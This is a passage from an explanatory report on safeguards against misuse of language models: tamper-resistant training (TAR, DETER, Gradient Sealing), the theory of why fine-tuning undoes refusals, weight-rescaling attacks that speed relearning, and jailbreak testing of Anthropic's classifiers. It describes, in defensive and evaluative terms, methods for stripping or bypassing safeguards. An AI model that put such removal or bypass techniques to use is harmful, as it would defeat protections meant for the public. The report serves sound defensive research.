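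TAR's training runs allow a rough estimate of the asymmetry ratio. If each of the 750 rounds simulated one attack of 64 steps, the developer ran 48,000 steps, though the true number may be lower because the researchers also used a shortcut for sampling attacks. If every step takes the same amount of computing, the ratio would be about 0.1 for an attack of 5,000 steps, 0.01 for one of 500 steps, and 0.001 for one of 66 steps. So even if the original claim is correct, it does not establish that TAR takes more effort to remove than to install. These ratios also leave out the model's loss of general knowledge, which is probably the largest drawback of installing TAR.

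### Why a defence does better in its maker's tests

A developer usually keeps improving a defence until the available attacks fail. TAR's developers chose many of their attacks early and added others when they found ones that broke intermediate versions. This is good practice and probably makes the defence stronger, but it also means the final version was developed to survive those attacks. Its score against them is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against the new attacks that an outside tester will keep trying until one works.

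The attacks used in training also tend to resemble those used in testing. Casper and colleagues note that methods like TAR each train against a narrow class of tampering. They suggest more varied simulated attacks might give broader resistance, but think there may be a basic limit to what any training after pretraining can remove or make inaccessible.

Attack settings that work well on an ordinary model may work badly on a protected one, so an evaluator who tunes an attack only on the unprotected model will tend to overestimate the protection. Glarou and Jaggi searched separately for the fastest attack on each of their models, and in several cases the best learning rate differed between the protected model and the filtered one.

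Test results also depend on when the model is measured. Many evaluations measure a model only before and after an attack. If a dangerous ability returns halfway through and too much fine-tuning then ruins the model, the final score will be low, even though the attacker could have stopped earlier and kept a working model. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore introduces a testing framework that tracks the model throughout the fine-tuning run.

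Outside testers can make the opposite mistake by counting an attack as a success even though it ruined the model. *TamperBench* guarded against this. On balance, however, the errors probably make defences look stronger than they are.

Few companies publish tests of this kind before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to narrow, precisely defined threats that they have tested thoroughly. A claim such as "resists these 26 attacks for 500 steps" is more useful than "tamper-resistant" to a company deciding whether to release a model.

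### DETER: suppression during pretraining

TAR starts with a finished model, whereas DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, is applied during pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, and then trained the model on the rest, with one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps. A suppression step changes the weights to raise the loss on a batch of the removed documents instead of lowering it, a technique called gradient ascent.

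Gradient ascent is an old and fairly crude unlearning method, and it did little when the researchers applied it to a finished model. In a model with 521 million weights, an attacker needed 1.06 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. When the researchers spread gradient ascent through pretraining instead, the attacker needed 13.5 times as many. They suggest that the two kinds of training step complement each other, with gradient ascent suppressing medical predictions while ordinary training keeps rebuilding everything else.

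The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to lower each model's loss on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, to that of an unfiltered model. The last column is calculated from the 20 tokens per weight used in pretraining.

| Weights | Filtering alone | DETER | Multiple | DETER recovery as share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3.0 | 0.017% |
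| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.010% |

For the largest model, which read about 20.6 billion tokens in pretraining, the two costs are

recovery: 2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.010% of pretraining

added training: 1 / 50 = 2% of pretraining, or about 412 million tokens' worth

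The asymmetry ratio, which divides the attack's compute by that of the suppression steps, is about 0.005, without counting the filter. At $3.30 per exaFLOP, the suppression steps cost about $8 and the attack about four cents. With filtering alone, the attack would have cost about a fifth of a cent, so the 20-fold gain added roughly four cents to the attacker's costs.

The multiple is also less precise than it looks. Each attack step used about 41,000 tokens, so the filtered model recovered in two or three steps and the DETER model in about 51. The multiple is about 25 if the filtered model took two steps and about 17 if it took three.

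Larger models needed more tokens for recovery, but they had also been pretrained on more. The attacker's effort as a share of pretraining did not clearly rise with model size. If that share stayed at 0.01% for a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, recovery would cost about $10,000 and the suppression steps $2 million. The true figures could be quite different, because this estimate goes far beyond the tested range and leading models are often trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight.

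The models recovered more slowly on medical exams and question sets than on PubMed text. In the model with 521 million weights, DETER had raised the loss on correct answers to these questions to 5.3 above the unfiltered model's. Once the DETER model's loss on PubMed had fallen to match the unfiltered model's, its loss on the medical questions was still 2.3 higher, compared with 1.5 higher for the model protected by filtering alone. An attacker who wants a model that can answer medical questions would therefore need more than the two million tokens in the table.

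How much more is unclear. The researchers continued the attack on their largest model to 16 million tokens, almost eight times as many. DETER still did worse on medical questions than filtering alone, but it no longer had an advantage over token filtering. This longer attack did not undo all the protection, but it would cost only about 33 cents.

**Damage outside medicine.** DETER was fairly selective in suppressing medical knowledge. It did little harm to general knowledge, but biology suffered more because it overlaps with medicine. In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on medical questions by 4.09 relative to the unfiltered model, and the loss on biology questions by 0.59. The increase for biology was 0.44 with filtering alone and 1.01 with token filtering.

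Testing a model before an attack can give a misleading picture of its resistance, as one variant shows. The researchers normally had the training software keep separate running averages of past updates for the ordinary and the suppression steps. When they used shared averages in a model with 224 million weights, the loss on PubMed rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1. The suppression looked much stronger, but nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker needed fewer tokens overall than with separate averages.

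Suppression can also begin partway through pretraining. Starting it 60% of the way through, with the same number of suppression steps, raised the multiple for the 521-million-weight model from 13.5 to 16 but did more damage to its ability in biology. A late start could help a developer who discovers a weakness during a long run. However, the models in that test had been trained on filtered text from the start. A test on the smallest model suggested that suppression still helps without filtering, but that the two work much better together.

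All of these results come from the methods' inventors, who tested on one subject with one pretraining run per model. Glarou and Jaggi searched for strong fine-tuning settings, which makes their numbers more believable than most, but they did not try other kinds of tampering.

### Gradient Sealing

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to block learning inside the network. Fine-tuning uses gradients to set the direction and size of the change to each weight. Two models can give identical answers but have very different gradients.

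In a toy network from the paper, the answer to a forbidden question is *w* × *u*, where *u* is the strength of an internal signal and *w* is a weight that unlearning has set to 0. The answer is then 0 whatever *u* is. But one training step towards the forbidden answer changes *w* in proportion to *u*, and the network multiplies the new *w* by *u*, so the answer changes in proportion to *u*². If *u* is 0.1 instead of 1, the answer moves only a hundredth as far.

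Gradient Sealing aims for a similar effect in real models, using the gates that control how strongly signals pass through each layer. In Llama and Qwen models, each gate applies a function called SiLU to its input. SiLU's slope is 0.5 at an input of 0, about 0.05 in size at −4 and about 0.001 at −9. The gradient through a gate is proportional to this slope, so a gate with a very negative input hardly learns.

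The method first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise. It then discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains the model to keep those inputs low. The objective is

*L* = *L*_sup + λ_s · *L*_seal + λ_r · *L*_ret

*L*_sup discourages forbidden answers, and *L*_ret preserves ordinary abilities. *L*_seal applies a penalty of (*u* − τ)² to any selected gate whose input *u* is above a threshold τ. With a threshold of −4, for instance, an input of −1 contributes a penalty of 9 to the average.

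The researchers tested whether this could keep a model from learning facts about 20 invented authors. The defender had ten questions and answers about each author, and the attacker had ten different ones. The score is the longest stretch at the end of an answer that the model can predict without a mistake, as a share of the whole answer. The table shows the highest score during ten passes through the attacker's data, ignoring any point at which the model had lost more than 10% of its general usefulness.

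| Model | No safeguard | Gradient Sealing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 50.1% | 27.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 50.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 53.7% | 86.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 6.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 66.1% | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Gradient Sealing did best on four of the six models, mostly by small margins. On the two largest, it gave no protection by this measure. The attack worked better on the sealed 8-billion-weight Llama model than on the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one lost its usefulness earlier in the attack. When the defender had the attacker's exact data, the sealed 9-billion-weight Qwen model scored 45% after five passes, compared with 91% without a safeguard, but the attacker could still reach 96% within ten passes.

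The method looks better on hazardous knowledge, but the attack used to test it was probably too weak to separate a durable safeguard from a fragile one. The attack ran for 150 steps in total and would have cost less than 20 cents. After 125 attack steps, a sealed version of Zephyr scored 34.1% on WMDP biosecurity, compared with 65.4% for the ordinary model. RMU scored 34.8% under the same attack, although it had failed in the TAR experiments, with an average score of 64.9% after attack. The models differ, but the weak attack is the most likely explanation for RMU's better result here.

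Measurements inside the 2-billion-weight Qwen model suggest that sealing has a weak and largely reversible effect. It reduced the average slope of the selected gates by only 23%, and ten passes of the attack reversed about 70% of that reduction. The model also learned faster during the attack than one protected by a rival method, NPO+SAM, with its score rising by 2.0 percentage points compared with 0.8. It finished slightly lower only because it had started lower. Sealing did help, since removing it from the method or choosing gates at random gave worse results, but all these comparisons come from single runs.

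### What honest users lose

Much of the value of open-weight models comes from people adapting them to their own work, so a model that resists fine-tuning too broadly defeats part of the purpose of releasing it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged this, but they mainly tested whether their model could still identify professions, and left its adaptability to other legitimate tasks for later research. DETER's tests measure a model's knowledge outside medicine, but not how easily a biologist could fine-tune it.

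Li, Wang and colleagues tested legitimate fine-tuning by training sealed and ordinary versions of three models on economics. Both versions ended with almost the same loss. On economics exams, the two sealed Llama models improved and nearly caught up with their unsealed versions, while Qwen got slightly worse with or without sealing. Afterward, the sealed Qwen model still resisted the attack a little better than the ordinary one, with a final score of 5.1% compared with 6.5%. A company that fine-tunes a sealed model for an unrelated purpose would probably notice little difference and not destroy the protection by accident.

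TAR is much worse for honest users, who get a model that has lost 7 to 13 points of general knowledge whether or not they ever fine-tune it. They face this loss even though, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports, some misuse needs no fine-tuning.

The hardest case is an honest specialist in the blocked subject, such as a vaccine researcher using a model that resists learning virology. Fine-tuning works the same way for the researcher and an attacker, so both face the same extra cost. At DETER's present scale, that cost is a few cents, which hardly matters to either. A version strong enough to stop a well-funded attacker would also stop most university laboratories, unless the developer gave those laboratories a model without the safeguard.

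## What theory says about the cost of removal

Nearly every safeguard built into a model's weights has so far taken less effort to remove than to install. Researchers may not have found a durable method yet, or the cause may lie in how neural networks learn. Existing theories give good reasons to expect refusals to be fragile and to doubt some claims of durability, but none proves that every safeguard must be easy to remove. The only firm upper limit on the cost of removal is the cost of training a new model, which is far higher than the cost of the attacks measured so far.

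### Models as compressors

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a trained model tends to spring back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from a link between prediction and compression. A program can store a text in fewer bits if it predicts the text well, because a token with predicted probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/64 takes six. Training a language model reduces the number of bits needed, so the model in effect compresses its training data. Its capacity is limited, and larger datasets have more influence on how it uses that capacity.

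Their theorem concerns three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment (examples that teach behaviour such as refusing), and an even smaller one that someone adds later. Let *k* be the size of the pretraining set divided by that of the alignment set, and *l* the size of the later set divided by that of the alignment set. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the compressed size of pretraining text and alignment text per unit of original text, adjusted to make them comparable. Lower values are better. When *k* is very large and *l* very small, the theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

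dγ₂/d*l* ≈ −*k* · dγ₁/d*l*, with dγ₁/d*l* < 0 and dγ₂/d*l* > 0

The later data should make the model slightly better at compressing pretraining text and much worse at compressing alignment text. As an invented example, suppose a developer pretrains a model on 1 trillion tokens and aligns it on 100 million, so the ratio *k* is 10,000, and someone then trains it on 1 million tokens of other data. If the model's compression of pretraining text improves by 0.000001 bits per token, its compression of alignment text should worsen by about 0.01 bits per token. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

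The theory makes two predictions. *Resistance* means that a pretrained model is harder to train towards new behaviour than back to its original behaviour. *Rebound* means that the further alignment training has moved a model from its original behaviour, the faster opposite training returns it.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It treats text as strings of two symbols, the datasets as independent, and the probabilities of texts within each dataset as following the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution. The researchers name the last of these as their main theoretical limitation. A more serious limitation for the question of removal is that the theorem describes a model that learns all three datasets together, in proportion to their size. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and has far more influence than the size of its dataset suggests. If the model in the example above learned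 all the data together, the alignment data would make up one ten-thousandth of the mixture and would hardly have changed the model in the first place.

The signs in the theorem also appear to be wrong. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the relative weights that the pretraining and alignment sets give to the same randomly chosen text. Under the theorem's own assumptions, when the later dataset is tiny, the rates of change are (apart from a common factor)

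dγ₁/d*l* = 1/(*k* + 1) − average of *X*₁/(*kX*₁ + *X*₂)

dγ₂/d*l* = 1/(*k* + 1) − average of *X*₂/(*kX*₁ + *X*₂)

Multiplying the first rate by *k* and adding the second always gives zero, which confirms the inverse proportion. But suppose *k* is 10, and *X*₁ is equally likely to be double *X*₂ or half of it. Then the first rate is +0.0016 and the second is −0.016, so the later data slightly hurt the compression of pretraining text and help that of alignment text. The signs are the same for any *k* above 1. The published proof seems to reach the opposite result because it drops a term as large as the answer. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that the smaller dataset is more sensitive, but not the claim that the model moves back towards pretraining, which needs evidence from experiments.

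### Resistance and rebound in practice

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Going backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. With safety data, though, the backward loss was only 0.3% to 17% lower, while the theory suggests a difference of orders of magnitude. The two directions also use different texts, so the backward loss may be lower because the earlier models' answers are easier to predict.

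The evidence for rebound is more striking. The researchers fine-tuned two models on varying numbers of safe answers, then counted how many unsafe answers it took to bring each model's outputs very close to those of the original pretrained model. Each ratio in the table is the number of unsafe examples divided by the number of safe ones.

| Safe examples | Unsafe examples, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Ratio | Unsafe examples, Gemma (2 billion) | Ratio |
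|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 961 | 0.96 | 923 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 844 | 0.42 | 853 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 801 | 0.16 | 709 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 729 | 0.07 | 598 | 0.06 |

With ten times as much safety training, the safeguard took 24% fewer examples to undo in the Llama model and 35% fewer in the Gemma model. If this held generally, more ordinary refusal training would worsen the asymmetry ratio, because safeguards would take more training to install and fewer examples to remove.

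Rebound also appeared with four other training methods, including RLHF and DPO, on a task about the tone of film reviews. It grew with model size among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining. A small model trained on 0.1 trillion tokens barely resisted being changed, while one trained on 0.5 trillion resisted clearly. Models trained first on negative reviews and then on positive ones rebounded too, so the effect isn't specific to safety. A likely explanation is that a short, late round of training is easy to overwrite with another that teaches the opposite. That would apply to refusals, but much less to a subject the model never learned, since there would be no old behaviour to return to.

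A later study suggests that the pull towards pretraining depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on sets of 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly each example would change the weights. The examples with the strongest effect left both models closer to their pretrained versions than examples with a moderate effect did. In a Qwen model, the strongest examples also raised the success rate of harmful requests from 2.1% to 18.4%, while the moderate ones raised it to 5.8%.

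This loosely fits elasticity. The strong examples pushed the weights slightly more towards their pretrained values than the moderate ones did, but only in parts of the final layer. Many of the strong examples were questions with very short answers, which clashed with the chat models' wordier style. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use can avoid much of the damage by leaving some examples out, which is fairly encouraging, but an attacker would seek out those same examples.

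### Why harmless training drifts into trouble

Elasticity doesn't explain how fine-tuning on harmless data, such as arithmetic, can weaken a model's refusals. A model has billions of weights, and its safety seems to depend on only a few directions of change among them. If 100 directions out of a billion mattered, a random change to the weights would on average put one ten-millionth of its squared length into them, so we would expect harmless fine-tuning to have almost no effect on safety.

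Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain this by the way training changes course. They prove that safety degrades if a model and a fine-tuning task meet three conditions:

- Safety depends on a small number of directions, and the model's behaviour changes sharply along them.
- The fine-tuning task at first pushes the weights almost entirely in other directions.
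- As the weights move, the push turns towards the sensitive directions. The strength of this turn is γ (unrelated to the compression rates above).

A made-up model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Safety depends only on *b*, and the harm from moving it is 400*b*². The loss on the new task is −*a* − *ab*. At the start, training pushes only *a*, so safety looks secure. But once *a* has grown, increasing *b* also lowers the loss. After a short training time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *b* about *t*²/2, so

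harm ≈ 400 × (*t*²/2)² = 100*t*⁴

At *t* = 0.1 the harm is 0.01, and at *t* = 0.2 it is 0.16, so doubling the training multiplies the harm by 16. In the general theorem, too, harm grows with the fourth power of training time, because drift into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time and harm grows with the square of the drift. A developer who checks a model early in fine-tuning and finds no damage could therefore be badly misled.

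The same mathematics implies that accidental harm grows more slowly at first than harm from an attack. If the data push directly on the sensitive directions, as an attacker's would, harm grows with the square of time *t* from the first step. For very small *t*, this is much larger than the fourth-power growth in the accidental case. The theory mainly helps explain why harmless fine-tuning is risky, and it doesn't give a figure for the minimum effort needed to remove safeguards deliberately.

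Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but this is true only under their conditions. Their proof covers a short early stretch of idealised, continuous training, and its simplest version assumes that the original model meets its safety goals perfectly. They did find that sensitivity was concentrated in few directions, though the measurement was approximate. They did not test the fourth-power law over time or measure the turning effect, which would have taken too much computing.

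Their experiments tested the simpler claim that models give more harmful answers when their weight changes overlap more with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and had another model grade the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The overlap mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones when training changed all the weights, but not when it used LoRA, a method that changes far fewer parameters. The results also varied a lot between models. Full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems raised the Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.42 but the Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA the Llama model's score didn't rise at all. So fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does little or no harm, but nobody can yet tell from the theory alone whether a company's planned fine-tuning will weaken a model's safeguards.

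### No information, one step to recover

Both theories concern behaviour that a model learned late in training and only lightly. Unlearning and data filtering are meant to go further and produce a model without the dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger's strict standard for erasure was zero mutual information, meaning that the weights contain no information about the forgotten answers. A model that meets a standard like this might still relearn quickly.

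Rosati, Carbo and colleagues disprove this with a model that has a single weight, *a*. The input *x* is either −1 or +1, and the forbidden skill is to answer with the same number. The model's answer is *a* × *x*, and the developer releases it with *a* = 0. The answer is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the right one. The developer also never used the attacker's data, so the weight holds no information about them either. Since *x*² is 1, the loss on any example is

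*L*(*a*) = ½(*ax* − *x*)² = ½(*a* − 1)²

At *a* = 0 the loss is 0.5 and its slope is −1. One training step of size 1 gives

*a* = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and the loss is now zero. A guarantee based only on the absence of information would have to cover this model, so it could never promise more than one step of resistance.

The example works because the input already contains everything the skill requires, and the model only has to start using it. A language model trained without virology texts is partly similar, because it has still learned chemistry, general biology and English, which help it learn virology from a few papers.

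Adding a second weight shows that the reverse can also happen. Suppose the model's answer is *a* × *b* × *x*. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the model again recovers in one step. With both weights at 0, it gives the same answers and reveals just as little, but the slope is zero in every direction, so ordinary training never changes the weights. This second model still isn't safe, because an attacker can change its weights by some other means before training.

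Information can also remain while recovery becomes slower. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show, again in a one-weight model, that later harmless training can shrink the effect of a harmful example almost to nothing, so an attacker needs more training to restore it, even though the weight's sign still reveals what the example was. In tests on a language model with 160 million weights, relearning also tended to take longer if the material had appeared earlier in training. A developer who measures only how much information remains in a model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how quickly it relearns.

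### Rescaling the filtered models

The same researchers then tested whether this matters for a real safeguard, using the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Their test relied on different weights being able to produce exactly the same behaviour. If a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output. But the effect of a small training step on that output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second version learns about 50 times as fast at the same step size.

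Changing a full model in this way needs no training or data. The researchers made such a change to each model, then fine-tuned all four versions on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. The table shows averages over three runs, except in the last column, which shows medians.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
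|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the weights erased the filtered model's advantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on everything the filter removed, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the original results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

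That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The attack lasted only 293 updates, each on four questions, whereas the original experiments ran for up to 10,000 steps on scientific papers. It also used plain gradient descent, the simplest training method. More common methods adjust the step size for each weight separately, so rescaling may affect them differently. The researchers say that other methods need their own analysis.

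On new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just practised, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. Rescaling had closed about 60% of the original gap of nearly 15 points. With 100 test questions and three runs, chance could explain part of both the remaining gap and the improvement. An attacker could also try to speed up the unfiltered model. A fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model, but the experiment didn't include a search for either.

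An earlier test by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used one of the more common training methods. At the fastest setting they tried on the filtered model, the model took about 126 steps to pass 60% on WMDP biology. Nine safeguards added after pretraining, all on a Llama model, lasted between 20 and 66 steps at the same setting. The models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but it gives some reason to think that filtering does more than rearrange the weights. The rescaling result still matters for anyone who tests a safeguard, because a measured recovery time applies only to one version of the weights, and an attacker can often switch to another with almost no effort.

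### Slowing training has its own limit

If removing information guarantees nothing, a developer might try to slow the training process directly. The number of training steps needed depends partly on how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Where it curves more sharply, an attacker must take smaller steps to avoid overshooting. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used this principle to build the safeguard that takes under 15 seconds to apply. It left the model's answers almost unchanged and made fine-tuning fail at every training speed they tried, provided they set the safeguard's strength high enough.

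They also proved that an attacker who understands such a safeguard can undo it by making the model larger. If the safeguard raises a key measure of sharpness to some large value *M*, a model about *k* times as large can bring it down to the *k*th root of *M*. For example, if *M* is one million, a model about three times as large can bring it down to 100. The defender can raise *M* without penalty as far as the computer's number format allows, but the model size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of *M*.

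In a test on a small chat model, undoing the strongest of three settings took about ten times as many weights, and each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. An amateur would find this a nuisance, but a well-funded group would hardly notice it. Under standard assumptions about the network, the proof covers a broad class of safeguards that work by controlling the speed of training, but not every possible safeguard.

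### The cost of starting again

There is one attack that no change to a model's weights can stop, which is to leave those weights alone and train another model. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, leaves out attackers who train a replacement on the protected model's outputs, because no safeguard in the weights can withstand this even in principle. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train from scratch or to distil the model. For any safeguard in the weights, then,

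effective barrier ≤ cost of training a comparable model from scratch

This ceiling doesn't rule out an asymmetry ratio above 1. For the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the ratio measured in arithmetic operations was about 0.05, for an attack that only partly succeeded. If defeating the filter had required training a whole new model, the ratio would have been about 120. The attack was therefore roughly 2,500-fold below the ceiling, and no known theorem prevents a better safeguard from closing much of that gap. If a developer has to retrain a finished model to install a safeguard, however, installation takes as much computation as the ceiling, so the ratio can't rise much above 1 however good the safeguard is.

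The upper limit on the cost of removing a safeguard is probably lower than the cost of a full training run. An attacker may need only a smaller model that is good at one thing, and can train it on the released model's answers for everything the safeguard doesn't cover. Casper and colleagues list this technique, called distillation, among several kinds of tampering that nobody has yet studied as a deliberate attack on tamper-resistant training. The limit also falls whenever chips or training methods improve, while the safeguard in a released model stays the same.

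### What a guarantee would have to constrain

A promise of slow recovery needs a limit on how much an attacker can gain from each update. Suppose the loss on the forbidden subject starts at *L*₀, the attacker needs to reach ε, and no allowed update can lower it by more than δ. Then

recovery time ≥ (*L*₀ − ε) / δ

If the loss starts at 5, the attacker's target is 2, and each update can lower the loss by at most δ = 0.001, recovery would take at least 3,000 updates. It is hard to prove any useful value of δ for a real network. The limit would have to hold at every point the attack could pass through, because a network's internal features change as it learns and slow progress can become fast. It would also have to hold for every training method, step size and dataset the attacker might use, and for every rescaled or enlarged version of the model the attacker could make. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues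 derive conditions under which an attack must succeed within a certain number of steps, but they don't have the lower bound on steps that a guarantee needs.

Even if researchers proved how many updates it takes to remove a safeguard, they would have to convert that number into a cost. They would also need to specify which attackers the guarantee covers, since it could never cover those able to train a comparable model themselves.

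## Safeguards the provider keeps on its own servers

A provider that keeps a model's weights to itself can add safeguards around the model and fix them when someone bypasses them. These safeguards can hold up well against outsiders, but not against the provider itself or anyone who obtains the weights.

### Screening, checking and repairing

The main tool is a classifier that blocks conversations it rates as too likely to be dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that developers who offer a model only through an API can apply classifiers to users' inputs and to the model's outputs and internal activity.

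A provider can also verify its customers' identities and give a vaccine laboratory answers that it withholds from the public. It can look for suspicious patterns across conversations and close the accounts involved. Users may get around these measures by opening another account after a ban or borrowing a verified user's password. But when someone discovers a jailbreak, the provider can retrain the classifier and use the new version for every customer.

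### What screening costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

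*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the activations the model already computes while writing an answer. On a model with 27 billion weights, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together.

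In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system added 3.5% as much computing overhead as the previous one. If the previous system added about as much as the early version did, the new one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, excluding development costs. The provider pays for a data filter once but has to pay for screening as long as people use the model.

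### How the classifiers held up

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most dangerous questions in a field. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if, for more than five of the testers' eight target questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Overhead (previous system = 100) |
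|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Single classifier for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

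These numbers are encouraging, but the last row is based on a single flaw. At the previous system's rate, the testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in the same number of attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The differences among the three newer systems could easily be due to chance. The paid testers also weren't the strongest attackers available. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

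Getting past a classifier can also leave the attacker with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had worked on the previous system and found that the model's accuracy on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the large difference between the attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

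An outsider who finds a jailbreak has bypassed the classifier without removing it, and the bypass may not last. Anthropic, for example, responded to flaws in its previous system by building classifiers that examine requests and answers together. A working attack on an open-weight model, by contrast, will still work on every existing copy years later. Blocking dangerous answers doesn't prevent every indirect use, however. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that the outputs of a guarded model can help train an unguarded one.

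### Switching off, theft and release

The provider can switch off a classifier at almost no cost, and doing so saves a little computing. The asymmetry ratio is therefore close to zero, however much the classifier cost to develop. Only outside pressure and the provider's own promises discourage it from switching the classifier off.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so a thief would face only the safeguards built into the model. The provider's customers would still have to go through the classifiers unless the thief published the weights.

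If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers, just as someone who stole the weights could. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. The developer can take down its download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

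Keeping weights closed is therefore a fragile safeguard in one sense. It requires constant spending on security, and a single upload of the weights ends it permanently. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only after showing that the release is safe. This makes sense because developers who wait can still publish later, but they can't take back weights they have already published.

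### Putting a dangerous skill in a removable part

Classifiers leave the dangerous capability in the model and are meant to control who can use it. A provider could instead train one model with the capability for trusted customers and another without it for everyone else, but this means paying for two training runs. Gradient routing is an attempt to get both models from one run.

Gradient routing restricts which weights each training example can change, whereas in ordinary training every example can change every weight. When the training text concerns a dangerous subject, the software blocks most updates outside a small part of the network set aside for that subject, so the knowledge collects there. After training, the developer keeps that part to get the full model or deletes it to get the restricted one.

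In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tested gradient routing against filtering and unlearning on a model with 28 million weights. They trained it on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned trees or forests. When every such story was labelled, filtering did best and gradient routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU, as measured after retraining on 64 of the stories and corrected for the model's general loss of ability.

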